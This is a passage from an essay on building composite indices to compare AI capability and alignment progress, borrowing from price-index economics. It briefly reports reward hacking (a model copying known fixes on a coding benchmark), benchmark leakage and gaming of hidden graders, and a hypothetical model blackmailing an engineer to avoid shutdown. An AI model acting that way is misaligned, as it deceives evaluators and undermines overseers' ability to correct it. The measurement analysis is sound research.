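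The handbook also shows how much the weighting method can matter, using an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Patents received 17% of the weight under a statistical method but 9% under a method in which experts compare indicators in pairs. Switching from equal weights to the experts' weights moved South Korea from fifth to second and Norway from twelfth to sixteenth. Norway came fifth under a method that gives each country the weights most favourable to it.

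Economic weights come closest to prices. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for particular professions that weight each ability by how often the profession's real tasks require it. Business knowledge makes up 25% of the finance index, and legal knowledge makes up 30% of the legal index. These weights measure how often people need an ability, whereas a price would also reflect how much they gain when the model has it. A lawyer may only occasionally need to reconcile conflicting authorities, but may pay far more for help with that than for routine drafting.

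The legal index gives avoiding made-up facts a weight of 15%, the strategy and operations index gives it 5%, and the engineering and economics indices give it no separate weight. In a weighted average using the legal weights, a 10-point gain in legal knowledge would cancel out a 20-point loss in avoiding invented cases and statutes. It is unclear whether lawyers would accept that tradeoff, since an invented case can ruin an otherwise well-informed filing.

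Risk weights are the natural counterpart of prices for an alignment index, because good conduct is valuable mostly for the harm it prevents. Each weight would be how often people put a model in a given situation, multiplied by the harm a failure there would cause. Ravallion suggests basing weights on outcomes. If an index of business regulation is supposed to predict investment, its makers could weight each component by its estimated past effect on investment. Similarly, developers could weight conduct tests by how well each test predicted real incidents. That could work for common failures such as flattery or false claims of success, but the worst failures have never happened or are too rare to provide enough data.

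People who cannot defend exact weights may still be able to agree on a range. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component and check whether a country still improves under all weights in that range. This is more demanding than the usual check that two sets of weights produce highly correlated rankings. Ravallion points to a ranking of countries by ease of doing business for which an alternative method had a correlation of 0.982 with the original, even though one country fell from about 50th to 80th.

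### Arithmetic and geometric means

The weights in an average determine how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. The OECD handbook stresses this because people often mistake weights for measures of importance and assume that a large weight protects a component from neglect. In an arithmetic mean, other scores can offset a low one at the same rate no matter how low it is. The handbook gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14, while the second's is still 6.

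The United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index (HDI) for this reason in 2010. The HDI combines life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Until then, the index used an arithmetic mean, which treats the rescaled components as perfect substitutes. In *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for the Programme, Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) proposed the geometric mean instead. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defence of the change, explains that the less a country has of a component, the more it now gains from improving it.

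The change to a geometric mean made an extra year of life in a very poor country worth almost nothing in income. With a geometric mean, the amount of rescaled income that makes up for losing one unit of rescaled life expectancy is the income score divided by the life expectancy score, and in a very poor country the income score is close to zero. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) converted income back to dollars and found that a year of life expectancy was worth about $9,000 of annual income per person in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income per person by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's index score.

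Members of the team behind the index replied that these exchange rates were not valuations of life, because the HDI was never meant as a complete measure of welfare. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, finds this puzzling, since they had rejected the old formula because of its exchange rates. He seems right, because an index that rises when income goes up and life expectancy goes down implies a trade-off between them, whatever its makers intended.

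Computer scientists prefer the geometric mean for a different reason. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, considered normalised benchmark results, which are divided by the result of a reference machine. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 1 and 4 minutes, while B takes 2 minutes for each. Relative to A, B's times are 2 and 0.5, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. Relative to B, A's times are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 either way. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that B finishes both programs in 4 minutes while A needs 5. Someone who runs each program equally often would do better to compare total times.

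Geometric means avoid the problem of arbitrary units but are sensitive to where zero lies. Suppose one model scores 90 and 20 on two conduct tests and another scores 50 and 40. Their geometric means are 42 and 45, which puts the second model ahead. If the tests' makers had set zero 20 points lower, the first model would score 110 and 40 and the second 70 and 60. The geometric means would then be 66 and 65, which puts the first model ahead. Arithmetic means put the first model 10 points ahead in both cases. The zero of a judge model's rating scale is usually a convention, so using a geometric mean of such ratings requires a separate argument for treating zero as a complete absence of good conduct.

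### Should good conduct offset a severe failure?

In a capability index, it is reasonable to let high scores on some benchmarks partly offset low scores on others. A user who needs help with coding may not care that a model is poor at office work, and can use another model for that. Offsetting is harder to justify for alignment, because a million polite and accurate conversations do not repair the damage if a model sabotages a power station.

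The geometric mean's harsh treatment of a zero usually doesn't solve this problem, because severe failures tend to be rare and a rare failure leaves a high pass rate. Suppose developers give each model 10,000 chances to flatter a user dishonestly and 10,000 to commit sabotage. The old model flatters 1,000 times and sabotages once, while the new one flatters 200 times and sabotages twice. Although sabotage has doubled, the arithmetic mean of the two pass rates rises from 95.0% to 99.0%, the geometric mean from 94.9% to 99.0%, and the lower of the two rates from 90% to 98%.

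Risk weights can reverse the result. If one act of sabotage does as much harm as S acts of flattery, total harm goes from 1,000 + S to 200 + 2S, and the new model is worse whenever S is above 800. Under Seth and McGillivray's approach, if everyone agrees that sabotage is at least 1,000 times as harmful as flattery, the new model is worse throughout the agreed range. If estimates run from 100 to 10,000, the index can't show whether alignment improved, let alone how fast. The result also depends heavily on the difference between one act of sabotage and two, which could easily be chance.

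Allowing trade-offs can still make sense if the weights are large enough. Without them, a model that committed sabotage three times in ten billion tries would rank below one that did so twice, even if it behaved far better in every other way. Few people would choose between models like that. But a weighted sum also has the problem of assuming that failures do not make each other worse. The OECD handbook gives the example of acidifying pollutants, whose combined effect on plants is substantially greater than the sum of their separate effects. Bad conduct can interact in the same way. Deceiving overseers and pursuing a forbidden goal are much more dangerous together, because the deception hides the goal.

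Some methods rule out offsetting completely. Ravallion cites a proposal to judge a country's human development by its lowest component. Applied to alignment, this would focus attention on the weakest area, but the index would ignore progress everywhere else, and adding a test could never raise it. Another method, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, compares models in pairs and prefers whichever wins on more tests, regardless of the margins. The results can form a cycle. In an example from the handbook with 60 indicators, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Even when the method produces a clear ranking, it doesn't give a growth rate.

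Ravallion doubts that mashup indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows each component separately. *Pointing the way* (El Kotob, 2025) offers a modest defence of composites. El Kotob, who works on a United Nations index of knowledge, compares them to a stranger pointing out the road from Abu Dhabi to Dubai, which is useful even though the direction isn't exact. An alignment index could be useful in this way for common and reversible failures, where people can sensibly debate how much of one failure should offset another. But to compare the pace of alignment with that of capability, we need to know how much alignment has improved, as well as whether it has. Severe failures are better reported separately, as counts alongside the number of attempts, so that a large fall in flattery cannot hide a rise in sabotage.

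## Substitution bias and training towards the test

Fixed weights keep an index simple, but they go out of date as people change what they buy or work on. Economists call the resulting error substitution bias. It exaggerates inflation in a price index and usually exaggerates growth in an output index, which an average of benchmark scores resembles more closely.

### Beef, chicken and the cost of living

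A traditional consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate Finance Committee, uses an example of two goods to show how this can go wrong. At first, beef and chicken both cost $1 a pound, and a shopper buys a pound of each for $2. Later, beef costs $1.60 a pound and chicken 80 cents, so the shopper buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken.

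The original basket would now cost $2.40, so a fixed-basket index shows 20% inflation. This overstates inflation because the shopper avoided part of the price rise by switching to chicken. The new basket costs $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, which gives inflation of 3%. That figure is too low because the shopper preferred a different basket at the old prices. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, gives 11%.

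Real prices diverge more slowly than this. The Commission estimated that the US index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Substitution accounted for about 0.4 points, with 0.15 from switching between the index's 207 categories of goods and 0.25 from switching within a category, such as from one variety of apple to another. New products and unmeasured improvements in quality accounted for 0.6, and the move to discount stores for 0.1. Pensions and tax brackets rose with the index, so the Congressional Budget Office expected an error of this size to add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006. According to GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000), the Bureau of Labor Statistics made seven changes to its methods within three years of the Commission's report.

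### Why early weights exaggerate growth

The shopper's switch to chicken also affects measures of quantity. At the old prices, the value of the food rises from $2.00 to $2.80, or 40%. At the new prices, it rises from $2.40 to $2.88, or 20%. Growth is higher at the old prices because chicken, which the shopper now buys more of, was relatively more expensive then.

Producers create the same pattern when a better technique makes one good cheaper. In *Of economics and statistics*, Fenoaltea (2019) imagines hunters who catch 100 beaver worth $2 each and 200 deer worth $1 each. They then learn to imitate the beaver's mating call, which halves the work of catching one. They now catch 200 beaver, worth $1 each, while the catch and price of deer stay the same. Total output rises 50% at the early prices (from $400 to $600) but 33% at the late prices (from $300 to $400).

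This difference is called the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, and it can be large. Fenoaltea estimates that in Italian engineering between 1871 and 1911, the output of new machinery grew about tenfold and maintenance work grew by 60%. Their combined output grew 5.6-fold at 1871 prices but only 3.2-fold at 1911 prices. *Index Number Relativity* explains that Soviet growth in the 1930s also looks much faster at early prices because the relative prices of the expanding industries were falling.

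A short derivation shows when the effect occurs. For each item, let g be the factor by which its quantity grows and r the factor by which its price changes. Take averages across items, weighted by their shares of total value at the start. Growth at early prices, the Laspeyres index, is L = avg(g). Growth at late prices, the Paasche index, is P = avg(rg)/avg(r). Since avg(rg) equals avg(r) × avg(g) plus the covariance of r and g,

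L − P = −Cov(r, g)/avg(r).

For the hunters, the covariance is −0.125 and avg(r) is 0.75, so L exceeds P by 0.17, the difference between 50% and 33% growth. Early weights therefore give higher growth than late ones when the fastest-growing items lose relative value, and lower growth when those items gain it. The two sets of weights give the same growth if all values change in the same proportion, or if changes in value are unrelated to growth.

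Fenoaltea thinks that both figures for the hunters are wrong and that output did not grow at all, because the same number of people still produce beaver worth $200 in total. That makes sense for measuring the size of the beaver industry relative to the rest of the economy. But people who want beaver are better off with 200 beavers than with 100, and a capability index is closer to measuring this gain, since it is meant to show how much more models can do.

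### Computers in American GDP

Computers made the Gerschenkron effect a practical problem for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which valued all output at the prices of a single base year. Between 1985 and 1995, computer prices fell by an average of 11% a year while the quantity bought rose by about 21% a year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) calculated US economic growth in 1998 using different base years.

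| Prices used | Growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The Bureau limited the bias by moving the base year forward every few years, but each move changed the growth estimates for past years. Switching from 1982 to 1987 prices cut estimated growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. In 1996 the Bureau changed to chain weights. It now calculates each year's growth with a Fisher index that uses only the prices of that year and the year before, then multiplies the annual results together. However, the parts of GDP measured this way no longer add up to the total.

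Old weights can also make growth appear to accelerate when it is slowing. *Chain-weighting*, Steindel's explanation of the change for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of an economy that produces only potato chips and computers. Every five years, chip production grows by about a tenth, computer production doubles and the price of a computer halves. At first-year prices, the economy grows by 40%, then 52%, then 66%. With a simple form of chain weighting, it grows by 33%, then 27%, then 23%.

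Comparing how much capability and alignment progress have each sped up does not require a shared unit, but outdated index weights could make either appear to accelerate.

### Do benchmark points lose value?

A plain average of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks is a fixed-weight index. By the formula above, it overstates growth if points lose relative value on the tests where scores rise fastest.

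Developers put effort where gains are easiest, which is where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and rewards its successes, so it suits mathematics problems with known answers and programs that can be tested automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, which developers had explicitly targeted. It found none on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks with unusually tight limits. As models become good at contest mathematics, solving one more contest problem probably becomes less valuable relative to other skills, such as judging which research problem deserves attention.

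The value of a point can also rise as a test nears saturation. Someone who has to check all of a model's work gains little when its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but might stop checking at 99.9%. Suppose a model's score rises from 50 to 75 on test A and stays at 50 on test B, and points on the two tests start out equally valuable. The combined score grows by 25% at these starting values. If A's points halve in value, growth measured at the final values is 17%. If they double in value, it is 33%, and an index with weights fixed at the starting values understates progress.

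Fixed weights therefore probably overstate progress on exam questions and contest problems, and may understate it on long tasks that people want a model to do unsupervised. Chain weights would reduce both errors, but without market prices, someone would have to estimate each year how much a point on each test is worth.

### Training towards the test

Substitution bias can occur even if every score is accurate. New weights do not help when the scores themselves are misleading, as they are when developers train models to do well on particular tests.

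*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two forms of training towards the test. In benchmaxxing, developers train a model on material that resembles a benchmark, or tailor its answers to what the grader rewards. In benchleaking, the test questions get into the training data, so the model can recall the answers. Benchmaxxing alone can raise scores substantially. In an experiment in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), training a small model on benchmarks' official practice material raised its score on a Chinese-language test from 24.18 to 48.62.

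One way to detect either problem is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may have been harder, and testing a model that had never encountered the originals would show how much of the drop this explains.

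The same study checked models' work for grading rules that the models had never received. One task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions didn't specify how high or low each voice could go, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden grader checked. A judge model found hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges are a textbook convention, but the increase between versions is harder to explain by guessing.

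The strongest evidence comes from base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The researchers gave four of them a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same tests word for word, along with their answers, including 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, 68.6, when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but it also misses any leak that the model did not reproduce exactly.

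Score inflation exaggerates measured growth only if the inflation is increasing. If training towards the test adds 5 points to every model's score, the difference in points between models is still correct. If it adds 2 points to an old model's score and 12 to a new one's, 10 points of the apparent gain are false. Kimi's results suggest that inflation does increase in this way.

A possible remedy is to let every model practise on a task before the test, so that none benefits from greater familiarity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the results can then depend heavily on the practice material, and proposes a method that needs no separate practice set. But practice would not prevent cheating during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, found that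 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on one benchmark came from looking up the known fix. The model's scores dropped sharply once the researchers restricted its access to the internet and the code's history.

### Selective reporting

Developers can also make progress look faster by choosing which results to publish. Suppose an old model scores 60 on each of four tests, and a new one scores 80, 70, 60 and 50. The average rises by 5 points. If the developer publishes only the new model's best two results, the average appears to rise by 15.

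*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported. A missing score, however, can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, and says they may have dropped the test because it was saturated or expensive, or for strategic reasons.

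*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' ability from many benchmarks at once, tested for the combined effect of training towards benchmarks and selective reporting. It compared ability estimates from nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with estimates from ten on which they had not. All 19 dated from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper equates 0.12 units with a sixth of a year's progress, though its main estimate of 0.55 units a year implies closer to a fifth.

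This suggests that the average effect was modest in the models examined, though the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Developers may also have trained on benchmarks they never reported. And a small average is consistent with severe problems in particular models, such as ERNIE.

### Is the bias the same for alignment?

These measurements all concern capability, but developers can train towards conduct tests too. A judge model that scores audit transcripts could also supply the training reward. Developers often audit their own models and know what the scenarios look like.

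Suppose a model blackmails an engineer in a test scenario to avoid being shut down, and its developer trains it until it stops. The model may have become more reluctant to harm people, or it may have learned how to act in stories about shutdown and might still do something equally bad in an untested situation. Its score would be the same in both cases. Measured agentic misalignment has fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's recent models, but that result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

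False progress is probably harder to detect in alignment than in capabilities. Customers soon notice if a model with excellent coding scores writes bad code, but they may never encounter a rare failure of conduct, or recognise it if they do. Letting every model practise before the test would not help, because practice could change the default behaviour that a conduct test is meant to measure.

Substitution bias can also affect measures of alignment. Suppose that in every million uses, invented citations fall from 1,000 to 200 while wrongly deleted files stay at 10. If a deletion does 20 times as much harm as an invented citation, total harm falls by 67%, from 1,200 to 400. Now suppose people have meanwhile given models access to company databases, so a deletion does 200 times as much harm as an invented citation. At these later weights, harm falls by only 27%, from 3,000 to 2,200. The early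 weights exaggerate the improvement because the failure that developers reduced most has become relatively less important. Both sets of weights show better conduct, but actual harm has risen from 1,200 to 2,200 because each deletion now does more harm.

### The effect on the gap

Targeted training may often have wider benefits. The two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* kept about four-fifths of their success rate on the changed programming tasks, and the small difference in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that most progress extends to benchmarks that developers don't advertise. Training a model not to blackmail people could similarly make it more honest in general. Developers could test this by training against one group of failures and letting outsiders check for different ones.

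Good conduct may need to generalise better than coding skill does. If four-fifths of a coding gain carries over to untested tasks, most of the benefit remains. But suppose a failure is equally common in tested and untested situations, and training removes 99% of it in the former and 80% in the latter. The failure is then 20 times as common in untested situations as in tested ones.

Errors in the two indices cancel out only if they are equal. Suppose we had a common unit, and let b_C and b_A be the amounts by which the capability and alignment indices overstate annual growth. Then

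measured gap = true gap + b_C − b_A.

Old weights on easily checked skills probably increase b_C, which makes capability's lead look too large, while training against known scenarios probably increases b_A, which makes the lead look too small. The Rosetta Stone comparison roughly indicates the size of one part of b_C, but we have no similar figure here for b_A. These errors could therefore account for all of a small measured gap, so even its direction would be uncertain.

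## Replacing benchmarks and adjusting for quality

Even with accurate scores and up-to-date weights, an index needs a way to continue when developers replace one test with another. A 2023 score on MMLU and a 2025 score on Humanity's Last Exam do not form a series. Price statisticians have the same problem when a shop replaces a discontinued product with a different one.

### Following the same product

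Price collectors normally use matched models. They record the price of a particular product in a particular shop, note its brand, size and other features, and return each month to price the same one. Any change they find is then a change in price rather than in the product.

This stops working when the product disappears. The usual remedy is overlap linking, which the IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for a manual on consumer price indices, illustrates with two models of a product. The old one costs 25 in January and 28 in February. The new one costs 30 in February and 35 in March. Both were on sale in February, so the statistician multiplies the old model's rise before that month by the new model's rise after it:

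28/25 × 35/30 = 1.307, a rise of 31%.

Comparing 25 directly with 35 would have given a 40% increase. The link treats the gap between the February prices, 28 and 30, as the value of the new model's better quality. That is reasonable if shoppers were choosing freely between the two at those prices, but less so if the shop was clearing out old stock.

Clearance prices can cause large errors in markets where models change often. In another of the IMF's examples, a product sells for 25 until October, and the shop cuts the price to 20 in November to clear its stock. A replacement arrives in December at 30. It had no price in November, so the statistician estimates one of 29.2 from the price changes of other products. The linked index ends the year 18% lower (20/25 × 30/29.2 = 0.82), because it includes the clearance discount but not the return to normal pricing. That result would be correct only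 if the new model were 46% better than the old one. The IMF advises against overlap linking for products with such rapid turnover. For other products, it suggests choosing an overlap month before the clearance begins.

### Linking two tests

Researchers can link an old benchmark to its replacement through models tested on both. Suppose Model 1 scores 80% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one, and Model 2 scores 90% and 30%. Model 3 is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 60%. Its equivalent score on the old benchmark depends on the linking method and on which model is used as the link.

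| Linking method | Through Model 1 | Through Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 60 × 80/10 = 480 | 60 × 90/30 = 180 |
| Difference in scores | 80 + (60 − 10) = 130 | 90 + (60 − 30) = 120 |
| Item response theory | 95 | 95 |

With ratio linking, Model 3 is either 6 times or 2.25 times as good as Model 1. The results differ because the old score rose by an eighth between Models 1 and 2, while the new score tripled. The results would agree only if scores on the two tests always grew in the same proportion, which is unlikely when one test is nearly saturated and the other is far from saturated.

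Item response theory avoids the contradiction by assuming that a single ability determines a model's expected score on both tests, and that each test has a fixed difficulty and slope that are the same for every model. The log-odds of passing one test are then a linear function of the log-odds of passing the other. From Model 1 to Model 2, log-odds rise by 0.81 on the old test and 1.35 on the new one, so one unit on the new test corresponds to 0.60 on the old. Model 3 is 1.25 units above Model 2 on the new test, or 0.75 on the old. Adding this to Model 2's log-odds of 2.20 on the old test gives 2.95 for Model 3, a score of 95%. Starting from Model 1 gives the same answer.

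This agreement does not show that the assumption is true, because a straight line always fits two points. A third linking model would test the assumption. If Model 4 scored 85% on the old test, the line would predict 17% on the new one. An actual score of 40% would suggest that the tests measure partly different abilities.

Real models do differ in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes for simplicity that one number captures a model's capabilities, though it acknowledges that one number cannot capture them fully. In its results, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Linking a programming test to an image test through Claude models alone would therefore give a different answer from linking them through Gemini models.

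Fitting all the models together averages out some of these differences, provided enough models have taken several benchmarks. The paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded any model with three scores or fewer. Very hard new benchmarks are the most difficult to place because almost every model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat. According to the paper, its estimates of their difficulty may be too high as a result.

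### Chain drift

An index that runs for many years needs many links, and errors in them can accumulate. One form of this problem, which economists call chain drift, occurs when multiplying a series of short-term changes gives a different result from directly comparing the first and last periods.

A Törnqvist index can show a fall in prices even when every price is back where it started. Suppose a household spends half its budget on washing powder and half on bread, and the price of bread never changes. Powder goes on sale at half price for a month, so the household stocks up and powder takes 80% of its spending. The next month, the price of powder returns to normal, but the household still has plenty left and spends 20% of its budget on it. The fall in the price of powder has a weight of 65% (the average of 50% and 80%) and multiplies the index by 0.64. The rise has a weight of 50% and multiplies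 it by 1.41. The index ends at 0.90, a 10% fall.

Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, found large chain drift in data on household purchases of more than 290,000 groceries and other everyday products. A Törnqvist index chained monthly showed prices falling by 16% between 2012 and 2019, while a method that avoids chain drift showed them rising by 2.5%. Keeping the original basket would not have solved the problem, because only 32% of spending in the last month went on products that people had also bought in the first month.

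The better method is multilateral, which means that it uses data from many periods to compare any two. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a version called GEKS-Törnqvist. To compare months a and b, it calculates the price change from a to b by way of every month k in a window of K months, and takes the geometric mean:

GEKS(a, b) = [∏ₖ P(a, k) × P(k, b)]^(1/K),

where P is the ordinary Törnqvist index between two months. In the washing powder example, the routes through the first and third months give 1 and the route through the second gives 0.90. Their geometric mean is 0.97, so the false fall shrinks from 10% to 3%. New products can also influence the result through the months in which they were on sale. Within the window, the growth from one month to another no longer depends on the route between them.

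However, each new month of data changes the results for earlier months, which ONS calls the revision problem. Official price indices are normally not revised, so statisticians calculate the index over a moving window, usually of 25 months, and splice each new window onto the published series. Splicing brings back a little chain drift, and Fox and colleagues found that the rate at which products entered and left the market best predicted how much. Kurtzon (2025) tries to reduce this problem by combining multilateral indices with statistical adjustments for quality.

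Epoch AI's index resembles a multilateral index because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. Each model gets one ability estimate, so the index has no chain drift within a single set of estimates. But when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index, the scores of old models can change, and so can the growth rate between them. A capability trend published in January may therefore need updating before it is compared with an alignment trend published in June.

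### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to choose when to link two benchmarks. It has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version to remove unfair ones. It became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

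One reason was that many of the remaining problems were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name not given in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge of the tests might struggle to score much above 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to its own tests on the benchmark, had put the error rate at 5–10%.

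The other reason was that the models' training data included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some problems. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

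Passing the tests also did not guarantee that a solution was good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Like other score inflation, this distorts percentage growth only if the proportion of unusable solutions changes.

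Linking SWE-bench Verified to a successor through the latest models would be unreliable because their scores on the old test are close to the ceiling and partly reflect leaked answers. Linking through earlier models would reduce both problems, but those models may score near zero on a harder replacement, where small errors have a large effect on a ratio. The best time to link is while models still have room to improve on the old test and can already solve some of the new one, so index-makers need to introduce a replacement before the old test becomes unreliable.

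An index that drops a benchmark also needs a sound replacement. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation within months in *Separating signal from noise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

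### Changes in tools, prompts and budgets

A score can rise even if neither the test nor the model changes, because it also depends on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that lets the model run commands and edit files), and how much text the model may read and write before it has to submit an answer. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and text limits for SWE-bench Verified and found that models' performance improved significantly. A chart that combined old and new results would have shown progress that came from the upgrade. Epoch AI retested key models under the new conditions and now leaves the old results out of its default chart.

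Retesting is a form of overlap linking, since running one model under both sets of conditions measures the effect of the change. Some differences barely change scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers, and estimates that this would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But harmless differences are hard to identify in advance. The Center for AI Safety documents even its hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, because infrastructure may affect results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had to include outside results in which different models generally used different scaffolds.

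The effect of a larger computing budget may itself vary between models. Consider these invented scores:

| | Small budget per question | Large budget per question |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 68 |
| New model | 62 | 72 |

If the developer tested the old model with the small budget and the new one with the large budget, the published gain is 12 points. With the small budget for both, the gain is 2 points, and with the large budget it is 4. The new model makes better use of extra computing, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the published gain came from the model. The same ambiguity arises when economists choose between early and late prices to measure changes in output.

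Researchers should hold the computing budget fixed when they study how much the models themselves have improved. They may want to include the effect of the budget if they are studying what AI can do in practice, since developers do give models more computing time, and cheaper computing lets more people afford it. An index can publish both figures. In tests of conduct, a model's growing ability to recognise a test also changes the conditions of measurement, but evaluators cannot reset that ability as they can a budget.

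### Hedonic regression

If products change too often to match, statisticians can estimate what each feature is worth and adjust for it. In an example from the IMF, a laptop with 12 gigabytes of memory replaces one with 8 at the same price, $899.99. The extra memory would have cost $70, so the old laptop with 12 gigabytes would have cost $969.99. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 7.2%.

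Hedonic regression estimates the value of many features at once from the prices of many products:

ln pᵢ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖzₖᵢ + Σₜ δₜDₜᵢ + εᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the price of product i, zₖᵢ is the amount of feature k that it has, and βₖ is the effect of one more unit of that feature on the logarithm of the price. Dₜᵢ is a time dummy, which equals 1 if the price comes from period t and 0 otherwise, and εᵢ is the error term. The coefficient δₜ estimates the change in the logarithm of the price since the first period for products with the same features. If δₜ is −0.10, for instance, their prices have fallen by 9.5%.

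No product has to be on sale in more than one period, so the method suits fast-changing markets. It assumes that each feature has the same effect on price throughout the periods in the regression. If the data leave out an important feature, the method can count changes in quality as changes in price. For example, if newer laptops are lighter and the regression omits weight, δₜ includes the value of that improvement, which then looks like inflation.

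The same approach can separate different sources of progress in AI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), used a regression of this kind to examine the objection that limits based on pretraining loss, as OpenAI proposes, would let models keep improving through later training. Ivanov's equation is, in effect,

ECIᵢ = a + bLᵢ + gtᵢ + eᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the pretraining loss of the model's base version, adjusted for differences in how models split up text, and tᵢ is the release date of the finished model. Loss takes the place of a laptop's features, and a steady trend over time takes the place of the separate time dummies. The coefficient g is the annual rise in capability among models with the same loss.

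The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so the trend at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. This ratio has no unit because both rates are in ECI points. If the result applied more widely, capping loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

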